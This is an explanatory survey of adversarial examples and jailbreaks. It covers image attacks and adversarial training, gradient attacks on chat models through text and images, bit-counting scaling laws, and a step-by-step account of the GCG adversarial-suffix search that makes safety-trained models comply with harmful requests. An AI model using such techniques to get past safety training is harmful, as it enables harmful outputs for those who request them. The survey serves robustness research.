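# Jailbreaks and adversarial text attacks as evidence on the robustness of trained safety dispositions

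## Adversarial examples, safety training and the question that joins them

An adversarial example is an input computed or chosen to make a trained model behave wrongly. The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly and altered them so slightly that a person could hardly tell. The network then gave the wrong labels the researchers had chosen. In one set of examples, it labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

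Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a failure that looks related. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get those requests answered. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had broken many image defences, drew the parallel in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A chat model may look well behaved in ordinary use, but safety requires good behaviour in the worst case, and image researchers had by then written some nine thousand papers on the worst case with little progress.

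The parallel between image and text attacks may not hold, because text differs from images in ways that could help the defender. It is also unclear what a successful jailbreak reveals about a model's safety disposition, the trained tendency to act safely across situations that developers hope to instil. Researchers have measured refusal more than any other example of this disposition. If an odd string of characters can stop a model from refusing, the disposition may have been only a surface habit, or every trained system may have such weaknesses regardless of what it has learned. This section starts with images because the arithmetic there is simple.

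### How a small change misleads a classifier

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and a classifier uses them to compute a score for each possible label. In training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss (a number for how wrong the output is) with respect to the network's parameters. The gradient shows how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixel values, keeping the parameters fixed, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. Carlini points out that anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it.

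The attacker works under a limit, because otherwise they could just replace the picture with one of something else. The usual limit, which researchers write as ε, caps how much any single pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the customary ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. Another common limit caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values.

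Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why so little is enough. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. All the pushes now point the same way, so the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. With 150,528 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per value (the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store), the shift is

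$$\tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9.$$

If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can raise a label's probability from 5% to 95%, even though no single pixel has changed visibly.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical net shift under random signs is about 0.015, nearly four hundred times smaller. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in practice when they added noise to handwritten digits. A network still classified about half of them correctly when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them. Computed changes with roughly a sixteenth of that strength reduced its accuracy to zero.

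Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that deep networks behave enough like simple weighted sums for the same recipe to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The guess was only partly right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced what a network computes between a picture and its attacked version and found many separate linear pieces where the theory assumes one. Attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, also work better than the single step, which would be odd if the network were linear near the original picture. The adding-up of small changes is therefore part of the explanation, but it leaves open why the learned function has such steep directions at all.

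### Why the failing inputs are there

One answer is that the steep directions carry real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function of the input, and a useful feature as one that correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn a faint texture that predicts "cat" as readily as it learns ears, and an attacker can then flip the texture without changing the ears.

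They tested this by making invisible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures until a standard network put each one in a different class, then relabelling each picture with that class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with dogs tagged as cats. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new labels at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Visible features could account for a little of that accuracy. But in a stricter version they moved each class to one fixed other class, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong label, and the network still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures. This would also explain why attacks transfer, meaning that a picture computed to fool one network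 often fools another trained separately, because both networks have learned the same faint patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the account has limits. Other researchers have built adversarial examples that exploit no such features, and a new network learns nothing from training on them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether the patterns count as useful features of the data at all.

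The other answer is about geometry. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a toy task in which a network must tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. They proved an upper bound on the average distance from a point to the nearest error that depends on the error rate but not on the kind of model. In many dimensions, almost every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers more than a negligible share of it, so even a very low error rate can put a mistake within a short step of nearly every input. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, takes the result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

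Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a newer geometric account that can be measured on real networks. They collect the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimate how many dimensions that set fills. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class vary along roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. For a standard network, the confident region fills about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and most of the images in it look like static. A region with that many dimensions passes close to every image. In their toy calculation, the squared distance from a random image to the region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had confident regions with fewer dimensions. This is a correlation,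 and the smaller region might be a by-product of robustness as easily as its cause.

Researchers still do not agree on what causes adversarial examples, and the answer matters for language models. If the cause is faint predictive patterns, a model trained on text could learn its own, and strings that mean nothing to a reader could contain them. Text might be safer if the cause is the number of dimensions, because it has fewer. Salvatore and colleagues doubt that text is safe. They think that, for any next word, exponentially many gibberish sequences would probably lead a language model to produce it, though they have not measured this.

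### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks found against it so that it learns to resist them. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut their network's error rate on images of digits altered to fool it from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or worse.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimax problem:

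$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful allowed change, and the trainer chooses parameters that minimize this loss on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the paper approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Robust networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, because classifying every point around each image correctly takes a more complicated boundary than classifying only the images themselves.

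The resulting protection covers only the attacks in S, which the defender has to specify in advance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an older experiment in which shifts of hue and saturation that would not mislead a human viewer pushed accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. A workable approximation of S exists for pixels, but it is hard to know how to define S for sentences.

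The 2017 networks classified 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 robust models from the field's public leaderboard, RobustBench, and the best on CIFAR-10 reached 75.28% under a stricter set of attacks. It scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so even the best robust model has lower accuracy when there is no attack. None of the 186 models is more recent than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or people may have stopped submitting to the leaderboard; Carlini described the same curve as a plateau. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved, and found that the most robust networks have confident regions of around 250 dimensions, far more than natural images have.

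More computing power does not look like a practical solution. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. Accuracy on attacked pictures levels off near 90% in their projections, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or about three thousand years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time. They then examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them, and by their criteria 727 no longer matched their original labels. The attack had, for example, made a horse look like another animal or like nothing recognisable. With three human raters this is a rough estimate, but it suggests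 that part of the remaining gap comes from scoring networks against labels that no longer fit the pictures.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, set out to produce the same effect deliberately. They attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, limiting the change to each image to a length of 30. Two photographs of this kind are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 don't affect human judgement. The 119 people they recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine animal categories. Changes computed on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but changes computed on an adversarially trained one moved about 90% of answers off the original category. When the researchers aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.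 Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

Adversarial training had probably moved the network's boundaries closer to human ones, so that the smallest changes that crossed them were now ones that people notice too. The match is imperfect, because people needed changes about twice as large as the networks did. The experiment also used only one family of networks and allowed changes ten times larger than those the most effective of them had trained on. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that neural networks are brittle in a way no training could repair.

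It also shows that whether an input counts as an "adversarial example" depends partly on human judgment. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, points out that a program can search for inputs that raise the loss, but a human has to say that the result still looks like a cat and that the network is therefore wrong.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next one. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, including harmful text. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow stated norms.

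Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a reply judged harmful. The figure depends on who or what judges the replies and on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has a success rate of 1% if the test allows one try per request and about 63% if it allows a hundred. Success is also harder to define than in the image case, where it is easy to compute whether the label has stayed the same. Carlini knew of no formula that returns one when a reply gives instructions for building a bomb and zero otherwise.

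An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can when the developer has published the weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as with most commercial chatbots. Black-box attacks are usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% when the attacker lacked its gradients. But withholding the weights does not fully protect a model, because an attacker can train a substitute that imitates it, compute adversarial examples on the substitute, and use them against the original.

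Two hopes for language models rest on the difference between tokens and pixels.

Text input is discrete, so an attacker cannot change it in tiny steps. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient does exist, but the attacker cannot submit a token nudged by 1/255, and the 150,528 tiny pushes in the worked example have no equivalent in text. There are also fewer possible inputs. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand make 10^5,000 possible texts, which is still far too many to check, whereas an image of the size above has about 10^362,500 possible versions. Carlini granted that this might make text a lot easier to defend, and an early comparison in 2023 at first seemed to support that. Carlini's own worry was about evaluation. A proposed image defence took two days to test, but nobody knew how to test a defence for a language model.

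The other hope is that meaningful input makes every attack visible, but visibility helps only if something besides the model inspects the text and can tell a suspicious input from an unusual one. People don't notice a slightly brighter pixel, but they can see a changed word. An altered request should therefore either read strangely, in which case a filter or a person could catch it, or mean something different, in which case the model may be right to answer differently. This would be a strong protection if attackers needed to hide their changes, but the person typing is often the attacker and has nobody to hide them from. In image attacks, the change had to be invisible to guarantee that the correct label was still correct. A jailbreak doesn't need that guarantee, because the request counts as harmful based on what the reply contains, however the input looks.

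### Existence, search and chance

Failures of this kind raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether failing inputs exist, whether someone can find them with little effort, and whether they turn up when nobody is looking for them. Evidence on one question can be of very little use in answering the others.

A defence can make failing inputs harder to find without removing any of them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a classifier that reports only its top label and hides the probabilities. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, and the attacker can soon find those images with a substitute model. The discreteness of text could protect language models in the same limited way.

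A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of safety unless the search was good. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and never found a failure much worse than the rest. This is decent evidence about attacks that use gradients, though it cannot exclude isolated bad points elsewhere. By contrast, Carlini demonstrated a defence from a leading security conference that was more accurate under its authors' own attack than under no attack. When he reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, accuracy fell to 5%. Automated search is harder over text than over pixels, so this caution applies even more to language models.

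In the concentric-spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, one network made no errors on ten million random test points, even though there were points on the spheres that it got wrong. Carlini argues that attackers are useful even to people who expect no attack, because an adversary could deliberately cause anything that could happen by accident, so if a capable adversary can't cause a failure, accident won't either. But a successful attack doesn't show that the same failure would happen by accident, since a failure that took a computer hours of search to find may never occur in ordinary use.

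Davis describes a case between malice and accident. In it, an AI system uses a learned function to judge its possible actions, and the function is right on virtually all natural inputs. If the system searches through enough actions for the highest score, it will tend to choose one that the function gets wrong, much as an attacker would, although nobody intended an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were already disputing in 2018 whether training by gradient descent can ever remove such errors. Even without any search, a test of ten thousand prompts will almost certainly miss a failure that affects one request in ten million, though the failure will occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion requests.

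## Text attacks that failed and image attacks that succeeded

By early 2023 many people had got chatbots to break their rules, usually by inventing a role or an excuse, but these anecdotes were hard to compare. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether safety-trained language models resist attacks computed by an algorithm (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). The best text attacks of the time mostly failed, but image attacks on models that accept both images and text succeeded every time.

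### Thirty tokens against a chat model

The attacks were meant to elicit toxic language, because a program can check for it by looking for particular words. Each test began with an ordinary conversation from a public collection. The attacker had the model's weights and could add up to 30 tokens, even nonsensical ones, to the user's side of the conversation. An attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

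Chat software makes this harder by putting markers around each message, the last of which marks where the model's reply starts. A user can't alter the markers or write anything after the last one, whereas attackers in earlier experiments could write right up to the start of the model's output.

To guide the search, the researchers scored each input by how probable it made a reply that begins with the toxic phrase. Once a reply has begun harmfully, the model tends to continue it that way, for reasons a later section explains. Checking a whole reply for toxicity would have meant generating it token by token first, which is slow and gives no convenient gradient.

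Carlini and colleagues tried two search methods from earlier work. ARCA improves the string one token at a time, and GBDA uses gradients to adjust a set of probabilities over possible tokens. They attacked GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training; LLaMA, which also had no safety training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further training that discourages toxic and other harmful replies. The table gives the attack success rates they measured with the attack tokens placed before or after the user's question.

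| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Safety training may explain the drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, but an attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. When the attack tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training. The 8% may be slightly too high, because the word check counted as a success a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

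### Missing failures that were known to exist

The numbers could be low either because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were too weak to show whether it was. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the same attacks on a set of problems that certainly had solutions.

They built the problems on GPT-2. They took a snippet of Wikipedia after which the model nearly always predicts the same token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Then they put up to a million different short strings of tokens in front of the snippet and recorded the predictions. Very occasionally a string changed the prediction. If the string contains an opening bracket, for instance, the model may close the bracket after "Barack" instead of predicting "Obama". The researchers kept outputs that about one string in a million produces and tested whether each attack could find any string with the same effect. Brute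 force had already found one for every problem, so a good enough search would have solved them all.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. When the researchers allowed ten times as many attack tokens as each problem required, the rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%.

This does not show that Vicuna had any failing inputs. The control used GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and its targets were harmless tokens. Those tokens were also rare, which made them hard to elicit, perhaps harder than a swear word. Still, the method missed nine in ten known failures on the easiest model in the table, so its failure to break a harder model does not show that the model is robust. The 8% is a lower limit on Vicuna's vulnerability, and the experiment did not set an upper limit.

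### The same model attacked through a picture

A model that accepts images usually has a separate vision network, which turns the picture into a series of vectors. Another layer converts these into the kind of vector the language model normally computes from a token, and the language model processes them along with the words. An attacker can therefore compute gradients from the first words of the reply back to the pixels, and use the same methods as against an image classifier.

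Carlini and colleagues attacked three openly available systems: Mini GPT-4 (an academic project, despite the name), LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted it until the reply began with a chosen toxic phrase. This worked in 100% of cases on all three. They set no limit on how far the image could change, but small changes were enough. The changes LLaVA needed were about a third to a fifth the size of those the others needed, although the three systems have similar designs.

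The result for Mini GPT-4 is the most informative because its language model is Vicuna, with its weights unchanged. Whatever safety training had done to those weights, it did not protect against vectors that came from an image. The attacks elicited harmful advice as well as swearing. One system refused to explain how to get away with murder, but began listing steps when the researchers added an adversarial image. The advice was poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited competence.

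They then conjectured that a better text attack might also make a safety-trained model produce harmful output, because harmful input vectors plainly existed and current text attacks missed solutions known to exist. By calling this a conjecture, they acknowledged a gap in the argument. An image can supply vectors that correspond to no token in the vocabulary, so the existence of a harmful vector doesn't guarantee that some sequence of real tokens has the same effect. A month later, other researchers confirmed the conjecture with a stronger search, which the next section describes.

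Image attacks have remained easy when the attacker has the model's weights. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) looked for a single image that would make a model comply with any request. They optimised it on harmless and harmful questions unrelated to the picture, so that the model would begin its reply by agreeing. On four open models, the share of unsafe replies to a set of harmful requests rose from 2–19% to 65–93%. A reusable text suffix, which they tested for comparison, reached 24–40%.

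Such images transferred poorly to models they had not been optimised on. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised an image on three of the models and tested it on the fourth, holding out each model in turn. Three of the four held-out models gave unsafe replies to 5% of requests or fewer. LLaVA did so for 32%, but it had given unsafe replies to 18.5% with no attack. Keeping the weights private was therefore an obstacle to this method, though it may not be a lasting one, since *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports highly transferable black-box attacks on frontier multimodal models.

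### Counting the attacker's bits

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, proposes that a picture can succeed where thirty tokens fail mostly because it gives the attacker more input to control. The paper, which first appeared in December 2023, compares the size of the input that the attacker controls with the size of the output that the attacker wants to determine. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

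Image classifiers are at one extreme. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, and the classifier's answer is a choice among ten classes, worth about 3.3 bits. The attacker has thousands of input bits for every output bit. A language model has a far larger output. With a vocabulary of 50,000, choosing one token takes

$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits},$$

and an experimenter can make the target as long as they like until the attack stops working. This makes it possible to look for the point at which an attacker runs out of control, which nobody can do with ten classes.

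The number of input bits an attacker controls depends on whether they choose tokens or set the model's activations directly. An attacker who types a token controls 15.6 bits. In a small model that Fort tested, with 70 million parameters, that token becomes a vector of 512 activations of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many. (The paper prints 2,048 at one point, but its formulas use 8,192.) An attacker who can set the vector directly, as an image attacker partly can, controls far more bits. A 224-by-224-pixel image holds about 1.2 million bits, compared with fewer than 500 in Carlini and colleagues' thirty tokens.

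Fort measured the control that these bits give. The experiment took a string of random tokens as context and another random string as the target. It then used gradients to find a change to the vectors of the first few context tokens that would make the model continue with exactly the target. There was no limit on the size of the change. With one vector under attack, the 70-million-parameter model produced targets of up to about 25 tokens, taking as the cut-off the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. With two vectors the limit was 53 tokens, with four it was 103, with eight 187 and with sixteen 346. This is close to a straight line,

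$$t_{\max} = \kappa a,$$

where a is the number of vectors under attack and t_max the longest target that the attacker can dictate. Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. It was 24.2 for this model and 128 for one with 1.4 billion parameters. In one demonstration, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in a single vector made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite about forty tokens of a poem. Distance mattered little at first. The multiplier for the 70-million-parameter model held steady with up to about 100 tokens between the attack and its target, and was still about 8 with 2,000 tokens between them.

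The multiplier naturally grows with the length of the vectors, so Fort also computes how many input bits it takes to control one output bit. This is the attack resistance, χ. For vectors of d numbers with p bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens,

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}, \qquad \text{here} \quad \frac{512 \times 16}{24.2 \times 15.6} \approx 21.7.$$

Resistance cannot fall below 1, the value for a perfectly efficient attack, because a given model cannot produce more distinct outputs than it receives distinct inputs. Fort's main finding is that resistance stays between about 16 and 25 while model size varies over orders of magnitude. This fairly describes the five Pythia models at the centre of the study, whose values run from 15 to 25, but three other models came out at 27, 29 and 49. The multiplier doesn't follow vector length perfectly either, since the largest Pythia model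 has longer vectors than the 1.4-billion-parameter one but a smaller multiplier.

### How tokens compare with vectors

If an attack's strength depends on how many bits the attacker controls, an attack that can only swap tokens should be much weaker, by a predictable amount. Fort tested this on the 70-million-parameter model by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the best, and moving on to the next position. Forcing one particular output token took 11.7 attack tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. The average, weighted toward the more precise measurements, is about 8 attack tokens per output token, or a multiplier of 0.12. Because the input and output are both tokens, the resistance is the same ratio, 8.3 bits of input per bit of output.

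One vector therefore controls about 200 times as much output as one token (24.2 against 0.12). The bit count predicts a ratio of 525, which is too high by a factor of 2.6, the same as the ratio between the two resistances (21.7 and 8.3). This is decent agreement for such a crude theory, given that the two attacks differ 200-fold in raw strength.

The test is not very demanding, though, because the theory doesn't specify in advance how many of the 16 bits in each number a model effectively uses. Fort suspects that models don't use all 16, and the two resistances would match exactly if they used about 6. Fort also expects tokens to be more efficient per bit because models are trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. Both explanations are plausible, and either could account for a discrepancy of this size. The token side of the comparison also relies on one very small model.

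### What twenty tokens could do

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much a short adversarial string can achieve. What follows is a calculation from the paper's numbers, and Fort did not test it on a safety-trained model. A string of 20 tokens carries 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits. At 8.3 input bits per output bit,

$$\frac{312}{8.3} \approx 38 \text{ bits} \approx 2.4 \text{ tokens}.$$

So an attacker could use 20 tokens to force two or three arbitrary tokens of the reply, but would need more than a thousand to force a harmful answer of 130 tokens. If a jailbreak had to force every token of the answer, this limit on text attacks would be a strong defence.

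The model can already write the answer, so the attacker only needs to move it from a refusal to an opening that complies. If the two were equally likely, this would take a single bit. Safety training makes the compliant opening much less likely, so forcing it should take about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its probability without the attack. A probability of one in a thousand requires 10 bits, and one in a million requires 20, which is about 11 attack tokens at Fort's rate. The full 38 bits would be enough to force an opening with a probability of about one in 200 billion.

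Moving from "number of tokens" to "improbability" is an assumption, because all of Fort's targets were random strings, but there is good evidence for it from work on vectors. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one trainable vector in front of an unchanged language model and optimised it until the model reproduced a given text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from books, but only 792 tokens of random words. The difference almost disappeared when they measured each text by its total improbability under the model instead of its length. The model perfectly reproduced any text whose total improbability fell below a threshold specific to that model, regardless of length. A likely continuation is easy to force, and a compliant answer to a request is a likely continuation for any model that would give one without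 safety training.

The same arithmetic applies to the failed attacks of June 2023. Thirty input tokens should control about 3.6 output tokens, and the toxic phrases were one to three tokens long. So on Fort's figures, inputs that would produce these phrases probably existed in most of the cases where ARCA found none on Vicuna. This is only suggestive, since Vicuna is a much larger model and might have higher resistance. Fort thinks that adversarial training, at least, probably changes resistance.

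The true ratio might also be lower than 8.3 input bits per output bit, because Fort's token search was greedy and a better one would need fewer tokens. Some of the problems in Carlini and colleagues' control experiment had solutions only two tokens long. Two tokens are 31 bits, and an output that one string in a million produces counts as 20 bits, so those solutions used about 1.6 input bits per output bit. This comparison makes attacks look more efficient than they are, because the researchers picked each target after seeing which outputs occurred. But it suggests that much of the 8.3 comes from the difficulty of searching, which could fall as search methods improve.

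### Later tests of the dimension account

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, returned to images with a cleaner experiment than comparing one dataset with another. They shrank the same high-resolution photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. Larger images were consistently easier to attack. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the average squared change per pixel that fooled the network nine times in ten fell about fourfold from the smallest size to the largest for one network that compressed its inputs as a defence, and about thirtyfold for an adversarially trained one. (The largest images have 39 times as many pixels, so the change summed over the whole picture did not shrink.)

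They also found that steering a network to a particular wrong answer was only a little harder than causing any error, and that the extra difficulty shrank as the images grew. We would expect this from Fort's account, because specifying one of 15 kinds of seed takes less than 4 bits, which is very little for an attacker who controls tens of thousands of numbers.

Their results give less support to purely geometric explanations. The theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable in high dimensions assume that each class of image spreads widely through the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real classes occupy a share of that space that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their estimates, one well-known bound gives a negative probability, which makes it uninformative. Attacks do get easier as dimension rises, but the way the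 networks are built could be as much the cause as the geometry.

Salvatore and colleagues, whose dimension measurements on classifiers came up earlier, also examined CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. Systems such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoders to process pictures. For a description like "a photo of a bedroom", the pictures that CLIP matched strongly filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions. The number was similarly high for a description made of random letters. Strong matches across so many dimensions would help explain why image attacks on chat models need such small changes, although Salvatore and colleagues did not test chat models.

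Kuratov and colleagues' work amounts to an independent test of Fort's scaling law for language models, with mixed results. They found, as Fort had, that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of learned vectors, and 16 vectors were enough to make Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also found that one learned vector can make an unchanged model generate an exact text. Fort and Kuratov and colleagues both tested several Pythia models. Kuratov and colleagues' figures for random words imply a resistance of about 14 for the 410-million-parameter model and 15 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one, close to Fort's 15 and 16, but about 13 for the 160-million-parameter model, where Fort measured 22.

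Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same length, so on the dimension account they should be about equally easy to control. But one input vector could determine about 295 tokens of random words in Llama's output and only 144 in Pythia's. In Fort's terms, the newer model, Llama, has a resistance of only about 6.5. Kuratov and colleagues found that other newer models of about a billion parameters also generally made better use of the input vector, and they suspect the quality of pretraining is the reason. If they are right, better training for capability makes a model easier to control per bit of input, even before safety training.

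## Nonsense suffixes found by search

Carlini and colleagues conjectured in June 2023 that a better search would break safety-trained models through text alone. In July, a team that included Carlini and Nasr introduced such a search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of about 20 tokens that usually reads as nonsense. On Vicuna, where the best earlier attack had succeeded 8% of the time, GCG got the model to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The increase was large, although the numbers are not strictly comparable because the goal was a toxic phrase in June and an answer to a harmful request in July.

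### Searching over real tokens

Like the June attacks, GCG targets the beginning of the reply. It searches for a suffix that makes the model start by agreeing to help and restating the request. It doesn't target a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be useless for the next request. The target includes the restated request because a suffix that only had to produce agreement could change the subject to something harmless, and the model would agree to that.

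If x is the whole input, suffix included, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the desired opening, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Each term measures how improbable one token of the opening is, given everything before it. A low loss means the model is likely to produce the whole opening.

An image attacker would now follow the gradient with respect to the pixels. For text, the software can write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The model multiplies this list by a table of numbers to get its internal vector, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros. Let g(i, b) be the gradient's entry for token b at position i. Replacing the current token a with b turns one entry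 from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so a straight-line estimate of the change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx g(i,b) - g(i,a).$$

One gradient calculation therefore estimates the effect of every possible swap at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of a hundred thousand, that is two million swaps.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a token swap is a large change. GCG uses them only to shortlist the most promising replacement tokens at each position. It then samples some of these swaps at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and makes the best swap. It repeats the procedure from the new suffix.

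AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, does nearly the same thing but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. GCG runs the same number of exact tests on swaps anywhere in the suffix. Zou and colleagues expected this change to be minor, but it made a large difference. They tested how often each method could make a model output exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta with much heavier safety training, the rates were 57% and 3%. GBDA, one of the June methods, and PEZ, which adjusts continuous vectors and then rounds them to the nearest real tokens, produced none of the strings on either model. The methods that kept testing real tokens therefore did better than those that treated text as continuous.

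The choice of search method mattered less when the attacker only needed a compliant answer. AutoPrompt then succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna and 45% on Llama-2, compared with 99% and 56% for GCG. Part of the improvement since June probably came from choosing a good target.

The exact-string attacks forced longer outputs than Fort's figures suggest, since on those figures 20 tokens should force only two or three arbitrary tokens. The harmful strings were ordinary language, which is much more probable than Fort's random targets and so easier to force. GCG is also a better search method than Fort's. Either difference could be enough to explain the longer outputs, and which one does can't be told from these results.

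### One suffix for many requests

A suffix can also work on requests that weren't used in the search. To find such suffixes, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each one only after the current suffix worked on the earlier ones. The suffix they found on Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 further requests, and the one they found on Llama-2 worked on 84%.

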